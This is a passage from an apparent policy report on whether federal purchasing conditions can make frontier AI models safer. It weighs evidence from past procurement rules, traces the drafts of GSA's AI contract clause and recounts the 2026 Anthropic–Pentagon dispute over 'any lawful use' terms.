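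The reply fails for the other developers. Safe Superintelligence could ignore the condition until it had something to sell to an agency, which might be years after it trained its first dangerous model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot could ignore it indefinitely. Mistral might lose a few sales through cloud platforms by ignoring it. Meta is harder to place because its offer of free Llama models gave it little federal income to lose, but it has other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, as its signature on the White House Accord suggests.

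A purchasing condition could also cover most training without covering most of the risk. The developers it misses include those with the least outside scrutiny and those whose models attackers can run without anyone's permission. The set of covered developers can also change. Carson's rule on affiliated companies deals with subsidiaries, but it would not stop researchers from leaving to found a separate company with no federal contracts and billions of dollars from private investors, as Sutskever did for his own reasons.

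### Where a statute has the same trouble

A statute could cover Safe Superintelligence, but one that depends on release, commercial deployment or revenue might not. Sexton's proposal for mandatory vetting applies to any company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States. He wants safety checks throughout development, but a company that never planned a release could argue that the law didn't apply to it. The ban in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill applies to commercial deployment, which Safe Superintelligence could put off for years. The FRONTIER Act's top tier has a revenue threshold, and Safe Superintelligence has no known product revenue. A law that defined developers by computing power and training costs would work better, particularly if it explicitly covered internal deployment, as the August blueprint does and California's law does in part.

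Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Congress could forbid DeepSeek to offer an untested model in the United States and fine it for doing so, but a company with no American office or assets could refuse to pay. The law would have more effect on the American companies that supply the model to users. It could bar cloud providers from offering the model and hosting sites such as Hugging Face from distributing it. That would make the model less convenient for ordinary American businesses, but a criminal group could still download it from a site in another country.

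When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, the American company could respond by switching Fable 5 off for its customers because it ran the model itself. Nobody can switch off a model that other people have already copied onto their own machines. A US statute would help against American developers that plan to publish dangerous weights, but once weights are in circulation the government is left mainly with defence. Its role as a buyer has some value there, because agencies can rid their own systems of the known weaknesses the NCSC describes and require their contractors to do the same, without any AI developer's cooperation.

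## Have past purchasing rules changed what companies do for other customers?

A clause that requires testing only for the model an agency buys would be more valuable if the developer then tested all its models the same way. Supporters of purchasing conditions often expect this kind of effect, because changing a product for everyone may be cheaper than making a special version for the government. Economists call such effects on other customers spillovers. Advocates usually cite federal technology rules as examples, but researchers have measured spillovers much more carefully for green buildings in California and open-source software in France.

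### Accessible technology and cloud security

Tillipman's main example is Section 508, the accessibility rule for federal technology purchases. Congress gave the rule real force in 1998, and detailed technical standards took effect in 2001. Tillipman writes that the rule went on to "reshape the commercial market without ever regulating it". She may be right that vendors preferred to build one accessible product, but she gives no figures on how many products changed or how many would have changed without the rule.

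Companies also had other reasons to act. People with disabilities have sued private businesses over inaccessible websites under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which applies whether or not a business sells to the government. The compliance documents that private buyers began to ask for are the vendors' own descriptions of their products, so the documents could become common without the products getting much better.

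The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) gives agencies a common security baseline for cloud services, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the analysis. OMB set it up by memo in December 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FedRAMP changed the federal market, because cloud companies came to need its approval to sell to agencies. Its effect on other customers is less clear. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for government work, and extra security there doesn't protect a hospital that uses the ordinary service. Some of their ordinary services also meet the federal baseline, but nobody seems to have measured how much FedRAMP improved them.

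### The defence cybersecurity certification

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took about fifteen years to reach contracts. Tillipman traces it to a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive but unclassified information. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), the CSET paper that uses cybersecurity as a model for AI, reports that the Pentagon at first let contractors certify their own security, but auditors who checked nine of them in 2019 found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic.

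The Pentagon then proposed that most suppliers pass an on-site audit before they could win a contract. After suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, it cut the number needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. An audit and certification would cost a company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. The requirement began to appear in contracts in November 2025.

Schoemaker thinks that companies often extend federal security practices to their commercial business, but he doesn't measure this, or how much federal purchasing did to spread the government's cybersecurity framework. Anyone can use the framework for free, so many companies may have adopted it because it was useful rather than because of federal contracts. The 2019 audit covered a small sample, but it is some evidence against spillovers, because contractors that neglected basic controls on the government's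 own information probably weren't applying them for other customers. CMMC also covers the systems that hold defence information, and a contractor can separate these from the rest of its network.

### A promise from every software vendor

The secure-software attestations were more likely to affect other customers, since agencies mostly buy the same commercial software as everyone else. President Biden ordered stronger software security in May 2021, after hackers entered federal agencies through a SolarWinds product. Anne Neuberger, his deputy national security adviser for cyber, said the order used federal procurement to "drive security in the software everybody uses", according to a news report republished by vLex.

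In September 2022 OMB told agencies to collect a signed form in which each vendor stated that it followed certain secure development practices. CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024) announced that vendors could start uploading the form in March 2024, almost three years after Biden's order. Agencies had three months from the form's approval to collect it for critical software and six months for other software, according to National Law Review.

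In his last cybersecurity order (Federal Register, 2025), Biden wrote that insecure software "remains a challenge". He also called for a new FAR provision that would make vendors submit evidence of their practices, but President Trump dropped that plan in June 2025 (GovWin IQ, *Trump’s Cybersecurity Order Adjusts Requirements for Software, AI and Other Technologies*). In January 2026 OMB ended the mandatory attestations, which had applied to critical software for about 19 months. Its *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) called them "unproven and burdensome" but let agencies keep using the attestation form if they wished.

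"Unproven" was fair, because nobody had shown that the attestations made software safer for agencies or anyone else. "Burdensome" is more doubtful, because Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, did not find the attestation especially burdensome. His *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* adds that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard. If so, the rule changed little at the best companies, and the weaker ones could sign without anyone checking. Lipner regretted the loss of a single baseline, because vendors may now have to spend time on different requirements from each agency.

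### Green buildings in California

The best evidence of a spillover comes from city governments. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED. LEED is a nonprofit's certification scheme that awards points for features such as energy efficiency. Simcoe and Toffel asked whether private developers in those cities, who were not covered by the rules, also began to use LEED.

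Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 cities that had adopted a purchasing rule by 2008 with 180 that had not. They matched the cities on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. Each year under a rule was associated with about 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED. They describe this as a 30% increase because the average city in the matched sample had 7.4 private registrations over the whole eight years.

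The effect also reached neighbouring cities. Cities that had no rule but bordered a city that did had about 12% more private registrations than similar cities elsewhere. This makes it less likely that officials produced the result by quietly favouring green projects when they granted permits, because officials in the neighbouring cities had adopted no green policy.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules helped because city projects gave architects and contractors trained in LEED their first customers. Until then, these professionals didn't want to pay for training without seeing demand, and developers didn't want to attempt a LEED building without trained people. Consistent with this explanation, cities with a rule gained more accredited professionals, though the evidence for that was weaker. The rules' effect was also no stronger in greener cities. If the rules had worked by making people aware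 of LEED, it probably would have been stronger there.

The 30% is not a precise estimate. When Simcoe and Toffel looked at changes within each city before and after it adopted a rule, the effect was still positive in the adopting cities but no longer statistically significant. The effect in neighbouring cities remained significant. Some developers may also have been preparing early for a law covering private buildings, and California's statewide green building policy did take effect in August 2009. The study also counted registrations rather than energy saved, and a developer can earn some LEED points cheaply, for example by installing bike racks.

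### Open-source software in France

To save money, France's prime minister told government departments in September 2012 to favour open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, compared France with 20 other European and OECD countries before and after the policy. He estimated that it led people in France to make nearly 600,000 more contributions a year to open-source projects. The number of French companies using open-source software also rose by 0.6% to 5.4% a year.

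Italy passed a law very similar to France's at almost the same time but never enforced it, and Nagle found no comparable benefits there. This suggests that French contributions to open-source software did not rise just because it was becoming popular across Europe, and that a purchasing rule has to affect purchases before it can affect anyone else.

Some of Nagle's other results are harder to believe. He estimates that the policy increased the number of people in French IT jobs by 6.6% to 14% a year, which seems far too much for an instruction about government software. Other changes in France at the time may explain part of the increase. The policy also increased demand for a product that was already free to everyone, whereas a safety condition requires a company to accept a cost or a delay.

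### Five thousand cars with airbags

The federal airbag purchases are closer to the AI debate, because officials arranged them after giving up on regulation. In October 1981 Raymond Peck, who ran the road safety agency NHTSA, repealed a rule that would have required cars to protect people automatically in a crash, with either airbags or self-fastening seat belts. According to Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, Peck claimed the next year that his efforts would put airbags in cars sooner than the rule would have done. (Albaum, a former insurance executive, had supported airbag requirements and doesn't claim to be neutral.)

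One of those efforts was a plan for the GSA to buy 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags. Ford filled the order with 1985 Tempos. According to NHTSA, the GSA later bought another 1,500 and the Defense Department bought 300.

Ford offered the same option to the public for more than $800, but few people bought it. Albaum reports that by May 1987, after a sales push, Ford had sold 1,014 Tempos and 439 of the similar Mercury Topaz with airbags. That was about a fifth of the number the government had ordered. Mercedes-Benz sold airbags easily to its richer customers without a federal order.

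Airbags became common only as a new rule took effect. In 1984 the Transportation Department required automatic protection in 10% of each manufacturer's 1987 cars, rising to all cars in the 1990 model year. The three big Detroit companies sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004) conclude in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* that the race to install airbags was "to a great extent forced by regulation". They add that buyers had begun to care more about safety, and that companies could have met the rule with cheaper automatic belts.

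The government's cars were still useful. Ford could draw on an idle pilot production plant to build them, and Albaum gives Peck some credit for making airbags available before the 1984 rule took effect. The government fleets, including police cars with added airbags, also gave NHTSA a safety record. The agency counted 167 deployments in crashes and knew of no airbag that had failed to deploy as designed.

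### Would it work for frontier models?

A spillover is more likely when the government is a large customer, when a separate government version would be expensive, and when other buyers can easily check who meets the standard. The table compares the cases on these points.

| Case | Government as a customer | Separate government version | Who checks | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
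| Green buildings | About 26% of US spending on building maintenance and repair | Possible, but the same professionals serve both markets | An outside certifier | About 30% more private registrations, with weaker results in one test |
| Open-source software in France | Governments provide up to 27% of software firms' revenue | Little reason to make one | The departments buying it | More contributions and modestly more use by companies |
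| Airbags | A few thousand cars | Easy, as an optional extra | Anyone can see whether a car has one | Very few sales before the 1984 rule took effect |
| Software attestations | A major customer for many vendors | Expensive | Mostly the vendor itself | Nobody measured it |
| Frontier models | A very small share of developers' revenue | Expensive for the model, cheap for its safeguards | CAISI, with no agreed pass mark | Too early to tell |

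Frontier developers clearly fail the first condition. Simcoe and Toffel themselves warned against applying their result where the government's share of purchases is small.

The second condition seems to be only partly met. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will usually sell the same one to everybody, so a fix made by retraining the model would reach private customers too. But many safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or checks on who is using it, are separate from the model, and a developer can set them differently for each customer. Developers can also offer separate models when a customer wants one, as Anthropic has done for national security agencies with Claude Gov since 2025.

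Rules about when a model is tested don't affect other customers as easily, because the developer can sell the model to the public while the agency waits for CAISI's test. Private customers would eventually benefit from anything CAISI found, but until then they would be using the untested model.

The third condition partly holds. A bank can easily ask whether CAISI has evaluated a model, but finding out whether the model did well is much harder, especially if CAISI doesn't publish its results. A purchasing rule could therefore make evaluations common without making models much safer, just as LEED certification doesn't guarantee low energy bills.

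Private customers also need a reason of their own to want the safer product. Simcoe and Toffel cite studies in which LEED buildings earned 3% to 5% more rent. A bank benefits from a model that attackers cannot trick into revealing the bank's records. The bank gains almost nothing from a test of whether strangers could use the model to make a biological weapon, because the harm would fall on the public. Spillovers should therefore be stronger for ordinary security than for the catastrophic risks that matter most in this debate.

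The California study does suggest a promising use of purchasing power, which is to help create a market for outside audits of frontier developers. Few organisations can do these audits, and they may hesitate to hire specialists until they have steady customers. An evaluation factor for outside audits could help bring them those customers, and insurers or private buyers could then use the same auditors. Since the White House Accord's signatories have already promised to hire auditors, the factor would add most by bringing in other developers and setting a standard for the audits.

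### Did these rules lead to laws?

FedRAMP is a poor precedent for a law that would bind every frontier developer. Supporters who see purchasing conditions as a step toward legislation can cite its move from a memo to a statute in 11 years. But Congress made the purchasing rule permanent without extending it beyond cloud services for the government. The software attestations did not even make it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

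California's green building rules are a better precedent. By 2008, dozens of cities had adopted some kind of rule, and seven of them covered private developers as well as the city's own buildings. The statewide policy followed in 2009. By then, thousands of professionals knew the LEED standard, which must have made a wider rule easier to carry out. Simcoe and Toffel did not study whether the city rules caused the state to act, and the same environmental politics could have produced both.

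The airbag purchases did not produce the 1984 rule. In June 1983, before Ford had delivered any of the cars, the Supreme Court decided that NHTSA had not properly justified the repeal, and that decision did more to bring about the rule. The purchases may have helped opponents of stronger measures. In early 1982 Senator John Danforth proposed a tax credit for cars with airbags and a tax on cars without them. Albaum recounts that Peck opposed the bill at a hearing, said he preferred a demonstration programme, and revealed that the government was negotiating with Ford to buy the cars.

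Danforth's bill failed, but it might have failed even without Peck's alternative, because the Treasury also opposed it. Still, Peck could tell senators that the government was already doing something about airbags, even though it had not agreed to buy any at the time. An administration with testing clauses in its AI contracts could make a stronger version of that argument against a bill like Warner's.

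## Can purchasing conditions be turned to political goals unrelated to safety?

The government bought cars with airbags because officials wanted airbags, but officials can just as easily use contracts to pursue goals unrelated to safety. Presidents have put social policy into federal contracts for decades. The Trump administration has used contracts to influence the political content of what AI models write, and for a few months in 2026 its main civilian purchasing agency proposed to forbid some of the limits that developers place on their models.

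### Sixty years of contracts as social policy

In September 1965 President Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate by race, creed, colour or national origin, and to take "affirmative action" to treat applicants and employees equally. Johnson added sex to the list in 1967, and President Obama added sexual orientation and gender identity in 2014. In 1969 President Nixon's Labor Department made builders in Philadelphia set minority hiring goals. The order stayed in force under several Republican presidents until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, though contractors could follow the old rules for another 90 days.

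Trump replaced affirmative action requirements for contractors with a requirement to certify that they ran no unlawful diversity programmes, and courts have mostly let such certification rules stand. Under his March 2026 order, a company that had to keep an affirmative action plan in 2024 might instead have to hand over records to prove that it treated nobody differently by race.

Policy on union agreements for federal construction has changed more often. The first President Bush barred agencies from requiring them, Clinton lifted the ban, the second Bush restored it, Obama encouraged the agreements and Biden required them on large projects. An AI testing condition could last as long as the 1965 order if later presidents saw no reason to oppose it, but any of them could revoke it.

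### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order directing agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Models should answer factual questions truthfully, and they should be neutral and non-partisan. Trump singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models' answers. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market but had a duty to be choosy about the ones it buys. Supporters of safety conditions make a similar case for using contracts where regulation is unavailable.

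Part of the order reflects what any customer would want. An agency needs accurate answers, and software in a benefits office shouldn't favour a political party. But as Tillipman (2026) points out in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, the same government that named its order after "woke AI" would decide what counts as neutral.

The White House budget office, OMB, followed in December 2025 with a memo on the unbiased AI principles. In it, OMB placed documentation and disclosure duties on AI vendors and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

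The Energy Department then wrote its clause on political neutrality, which makes compliance "material" to a company's eligibility for award and payment. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, but only if the lie was material to the payment. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. The label still helps the government's case, and a cautious vendor would take it seriously. An administration willing to write such a clause for neutrality could write one for weapons testing.

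### The March draft

GSA buys for many agencies, so its AI clause could affect far more purchases than the Energy Department's. The first draft, released on March 6, 2026, would have applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

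"Any lawful use" contract terms like this one stop a seller from restricting government uses that the law allows. The Pentagon had adopted the same policy for its own AI in January. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft came soon after agencies received orders to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

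GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A model could therefore keep refusals it had learned in training, but the vendor might have to remove a separate filter that blocked the same requests. Developers use such filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, and the draft made no exception for them. Some government scientists have lawful reasons to ask questions that a filter would block, but an agency could arrange access for them without making the removal of filters the default for everyone. Tillipman also noted that vendors often block medical or legal questions because the model may answer them wrongly, so removing those limits could make it harder to meet the draft's separate requirement for truthful answers.

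The neutrality term required "commercial efforts" to keep "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" from manipulating a model's responses. GSA could test for "unsolicited ideological content" at any time and keep its methods secret. If an agency cancelled a contract because the vendor had not complied with the principles, the vendor would pay reasonable costs of removing the system. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, warned that officials might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as forbidden ideological content, even though state laws increasingly require such tests.

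Other parts of the draft were more clearly related to security. The government would own everything its staff typed into a system and everything the system produced, including logs, and vendors could not train models on any of it. Contractors could use only "American AI Systems", with no components that foreign entities had made or controlled. Tillipman supported limits on how vendors use government data but thought the ownership claim went too far. She also doubted that anyone could apply the ban on foreign components to products built from layers of open-source software.

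GSA released the draft clause as part of a routine update to its Schedule contracts rather than through formal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Companies initially had two weeks to comment. After they objected, GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment deadline to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

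### The June revision

GSA published a much narrower version on June 17. It covered only LLMs that process government data, and it exempted those built into common products such as word processors. Crowell & Moring explains that the government's licence now extended only to the purposes of the contract and to the model's commercially available features. This seems to mean an agency would buy a model with roughly the same limits other customers get. Contractors had to "maximize" their use of models from American companies free of foreign control, but could keep incidental foreign components that posed no security risk.

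GSA's revised proposed clause dropped the mention of DEI but kept the unbiased AI principles and made them stricter in one respect. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that GSA removed the words "commercial efforts", so vendors had to ensure neutrality rather than try to achieve it. Vendors that failed got more protection, because the government had to give written notice, explain the basis for its finding and allow time to fix the problem before making them pay removal costs.

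GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade group, welcomed the narrower licence but said developers of open-weight models could not meet the terms that contractors would have to pass on to them. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Nvidia made the same complaint and that Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the clause. Palantir argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule and that a company could not answer for models it didn't control. A coalition of contractors told GSA that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality, and BSA, which represents software companies, called the neutrality terms infeasible.

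Most of these objections were commercial. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, separately criticised the unbiased AI principles. The two camps wanted the same term removed for different reasons, which probably helped their case.

### The text in force

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from October 19. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when an LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying and handles government data.

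The neutrality term is now much weaker. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA removed the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of a model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor resolved performance problems.

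| Subject | March draft | June revision | In force from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on vendor policy | The purposes of the contract | Summaries report no return of the March licence |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to avoid "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example | A firmer duty, without the DEI example | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy, but tests for ideological content remain |
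| Government data | Government owns inputs, outputs and logs; no training on them | No training; vendors keep their earlier material | New protection for records that reveal how the government works |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | "Maximize" American models; incidental foreign components allowed | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms on to fully open models or open-source components |
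| Tests for weapons or cyberattack abilities | No duty | No duty reported | No duty reported |

Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Tillipman greeted the removal of most of the neutrality language with "Hallelujah". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw less opportunity for "political weaponization" than before, but said an administration with an agenda could still interpret the duty of accuracy broadly. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject a company whose content they disliked.

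The right to suspend use at any time may add less than it seems to, because the government can normally end a contract for its own convenience. Still, the published June draft did not include this right, so the public could not comment on the wording before it took effect.

### A right to test, but no duty

The full March draft contains no duty to test for help with weapons, cyberattack abilities or loss of control, though the clause was an obvious place for such a safety condition. The detailed accounts of the final text describe no such duty either. Both versions let the government assess "safety", along with bias and ideological content.

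Some provisions could nevertheless help an agency that cared about severe risks. The final clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system its staff use, and the vendor must make its best efforts to provide the tools. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes another useful term, which requires a vendor to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new model before it replaces the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 days for a minor one. An agency could ask CAISI to test the new model for dangerous abilities during that time.

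Those terms don't require such a test or set a pass mark, and the vendor may already have released the new model to the public. The vendor must also tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails, but that could be well after the change took effect. The March draft already contained both this notice duty and the ban on refusals, so a vendor might have had to remove a filter to satisfy the government and then notify it that the model's guardrails were weaker.

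GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect data, so the omission of severe risks doesn't mean that it opposed testing for them. But GSA included political neutrality in all three versions, even though it is no more related to data protection than testing for weapons risks is.

### Why a safety advocate might distrust the buyer

This record supports an argument against relying on contracts. A purchasing condition has force because the government is free to choose its suppliers and terms, whether or not its aim is caution. The officials who write the terms work for the president, so they will tend to write what the president wants, and they can do so without a vote in Congress. Strengthening this power for the sake of safety therefore also strengthens it for a later official who sees safeguards as an obstacle.

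An official who wants fewer safeguards may even have a legal and financial advantage over one who wants more. A term that removes a filter from an agency's copy of a model concerns the product the agency is buying, so it should be fairly easy to defend in court, and much easier than a term that requires safeguards across the developer's whole business. Removing a filter for one customer also costs the developer little, whereas testing every model could delay sales to all its customers. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use shows that a company may resist for other reasons, but most developers have more to gain by agreeing. The harm from a missing filter would at least be limited to what government users did with the model, and there are far fewer of them than there are members of the public.

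Few procedural requirements would slow such a term down, either. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts public contracts from its usual requirement to take comments on new rules. A separate procurement law requires comment on many significant purchasing rules, but deviations let agencies act before taking comments. The memo behind GSA's deviations, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), keeps each one in force until GSA rescinds it or adds it to the regulation. GSA did not plan to publish marked-up comparisons of the old and new text, and the memo encouraged readers to make their own with AI tools.

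The history of the clause partly contradicts this complaint. GSA took comments on two drafts and held a public listening session, and the version in force is far less political than the first draft. But GSA heard mostly from companies that disliked the cost and legal risk. Companies might not object as strongly to a term that removed safeguards at little cost to them, but they would almost certainly object to a strict testing requirement. Consultation could therefore weaken a safety condition as easily as it weakened the neutrality term.

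The last step in the argument is the weakest. GSA did not need a safety condition as a precedent for its March draft, so advocates would not prevent political terms by refusing to ask for safety terms. Their choice of proposal still matters, because some proposals give officials more power than others. A requirement to test the model an agency is buying gives them little new power. Brad Carson's proposal gives them a lot, because a developer would need government approval of its releases to keep its federal contracts. An administration could delay approval for a company that had criticised it. The objection is therefore most serious for supplier-wide conditions, which purchasing would need if it were to replace a statute.

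### Ways to limit the abuse

Putting the terms in a statute would protect them best. After Trump revoked the 1965 order, federal contractors still had to take affirmative action for people with disabilities and certain veterans, because Congress had written those duties into law in the 1970s. Even these duties depend on the officials who enforce them. In July 2025 the Labor Department proposed dropping its goal that people with disabilities make up 7% of contractors' workforces. Congress could similarly protect an AI testing condition from repeal by executive order, or forbid agencies to demand the removal of safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. But either step requires an act of Congress, so it gives up the speed that made contracts attractive.

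Publishing the criteria would not require Congress to act. Carson asked for a public catalogue of evaluation methods and findings. Tillipman warns that vendors could tailor their models to fully disclosed tests, and some questions about weapons are too dangerous to publish. She prefers defined criteria and a process for fixing failures. An agency could publish which abilities it tests for and what result counts as a failure, while keeping the questions secret. Companies could then see whether officials were treating a rival more leniently. Publication wouldn't stop an openly political rule, since GSA's published March draft referred to DEI. But publication gave critics something specific to attack, and the reference was gone by June.

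Carson's other safeguard, recusal, would keep reviewers from judging a developer while their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with it. But the government has few qualified testers to replace them. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the rule would probably have excluded it from judging Anthropic's models just when the June order let its director decide which models were covered. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted exports of two Anthropic models the same month, a kind of conflict Carson's wording doesn't clearly cover. Recusal also wouldn't bind the president, who personally ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic. It would help most against a grudge within a single agency.

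Defenders of contracts can also point out that regulators are open to political pressure. The export restrictions, for example, disrupted Anthropic's sales to private customers. A law that let officials block a release would give a hostile administration more power over a developer than the ability to withhold federal sales. A statute would not by itself keep politics out, so it would need to be written carefully.

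Purchasing conditions are still easier to abuse than direct regulation. A statute can define which companies it covers and what they must do, and the Senate's draft bill would have let developers challenge a blocked release in federal court. A company that loses a sale can protest too, but it may keep quiet if it hopes to win the next one. Officials may also be able to pressure a company without a written term. Anex-Ries thinks the final GSA clause still leaves a little room for an individual official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", and if the vendor gave in privately, the public would have nothing to challenge.

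## Can an agency that wants the most capable model also demand caution?

An official with no political agenda may still go easy on a supplier, because enforcing a safety term usually disadvantages the official's own agency. If a model fails its test, the agency has to wait for a fix, use a weaker model or spend more on another one. A regulator that blocks a release doesn't lose a tool its own staff were waiting for. Agencies face this conflict of interest with any purchasing condition. A related conflict became public in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two limits that the Pentagon wanted removed.

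### The cost of turning a model down

Suppose the benefits agency has chosen a model to summarise its claim files, and CAISI finds that the model would help strangers carry out cyberattacks. The developer would fix the flaw for all its customers if the agency insisted. Waiting two months for the fix would cost the agency $2 million in overtime. Without the fix, there is a 1% chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage, of which the agency would bear $20 million.

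The expected damage to the whole country is $10 million and the delay would cost the agency $2 million, so waiting is worthwhile. But the agency's own expected loss is only $200,000, so if it considers only its own budget, it will waive the condition. These figures are invented, but the same gap exists for any risk that falls mostly on outsiders.

Officials do care about outsiders and about blame, and Tillipman expects the fear of blame to make agencies prefer tested models. But that fear is strongest when people can trace a disaster to a purchase. Nobody would blame the benefits agency if a criminal misused the public version of the model, whereas the overtime would appear in this year's accounts.

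The conflict is worst when one model is far ahead of its rivals, because the agency then gives up the most by refusing it. The most capable models are also the most likely to have dangerous abilities, so agencies will be most tempted to waive tests for the models that most need them.

### An office that works for the user

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar in Britain, has made a related argument about the public sector's own use of AI. The British government expects public buyers to turn principles such as fairness and safety into contract terms, which he calls "AI regulation by contract". In a 2024 article he described faith in this method as a "regulatory hallucination", an idea that sounds plausible but is wrong.

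In her Jotwell review of the article, Orla Lynskey explains that the method assumes a purchasing office can restrain both the company that sells a system and the department that will use it. But a welfare department's purchasing office works for the department, and its job is to get officials what they ask for, so it is badly placed to refuse them. It also has most of its influence before the contract begins. Afterwards, the department and the company can decide between themselves how to use the system.

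Using purchasing conditions to make AI safer assumes that the government writes the rules and the company follows them. Without detailed public standards, buyers tend to adopt the industry's own, so the company ends up deciding what "safe" means in practice.

In an earlier blog post, *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail*, Sanchez-Graells wrote that regulation by contract needs clear obligations, effective enforcement and officials with enough skill to manage both. He doubted that enforcement would work even if governments solved the other problems. A price cut doesn't repair an unsafe system, and replacing a supplier is expensive once an agency depends on it. Barring the company from future contracts comes too late to help with the current one. He added that buyers would not always have an incentive to enforce the terms strictly.

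His argument is strongest for terms that limit what a department may do with AI, because the purchasing office would then be policing its own department. A testing duty restrains the developer instead. But the department wants the model soon and the developer wants the sale, so both would welcome an easy test.

### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were purely contractual.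 Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude or enforce the policy by technical means.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" and remove its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Hegseth made the Pentagon's position a general rule in an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every Defense Department contract for AI services (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). He also told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

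On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

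Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. He formalized it on March 3 under two laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* notes that, as of September, no other American company had received such a designation.

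The negotiations had not quite ended. On March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

### The case for each side

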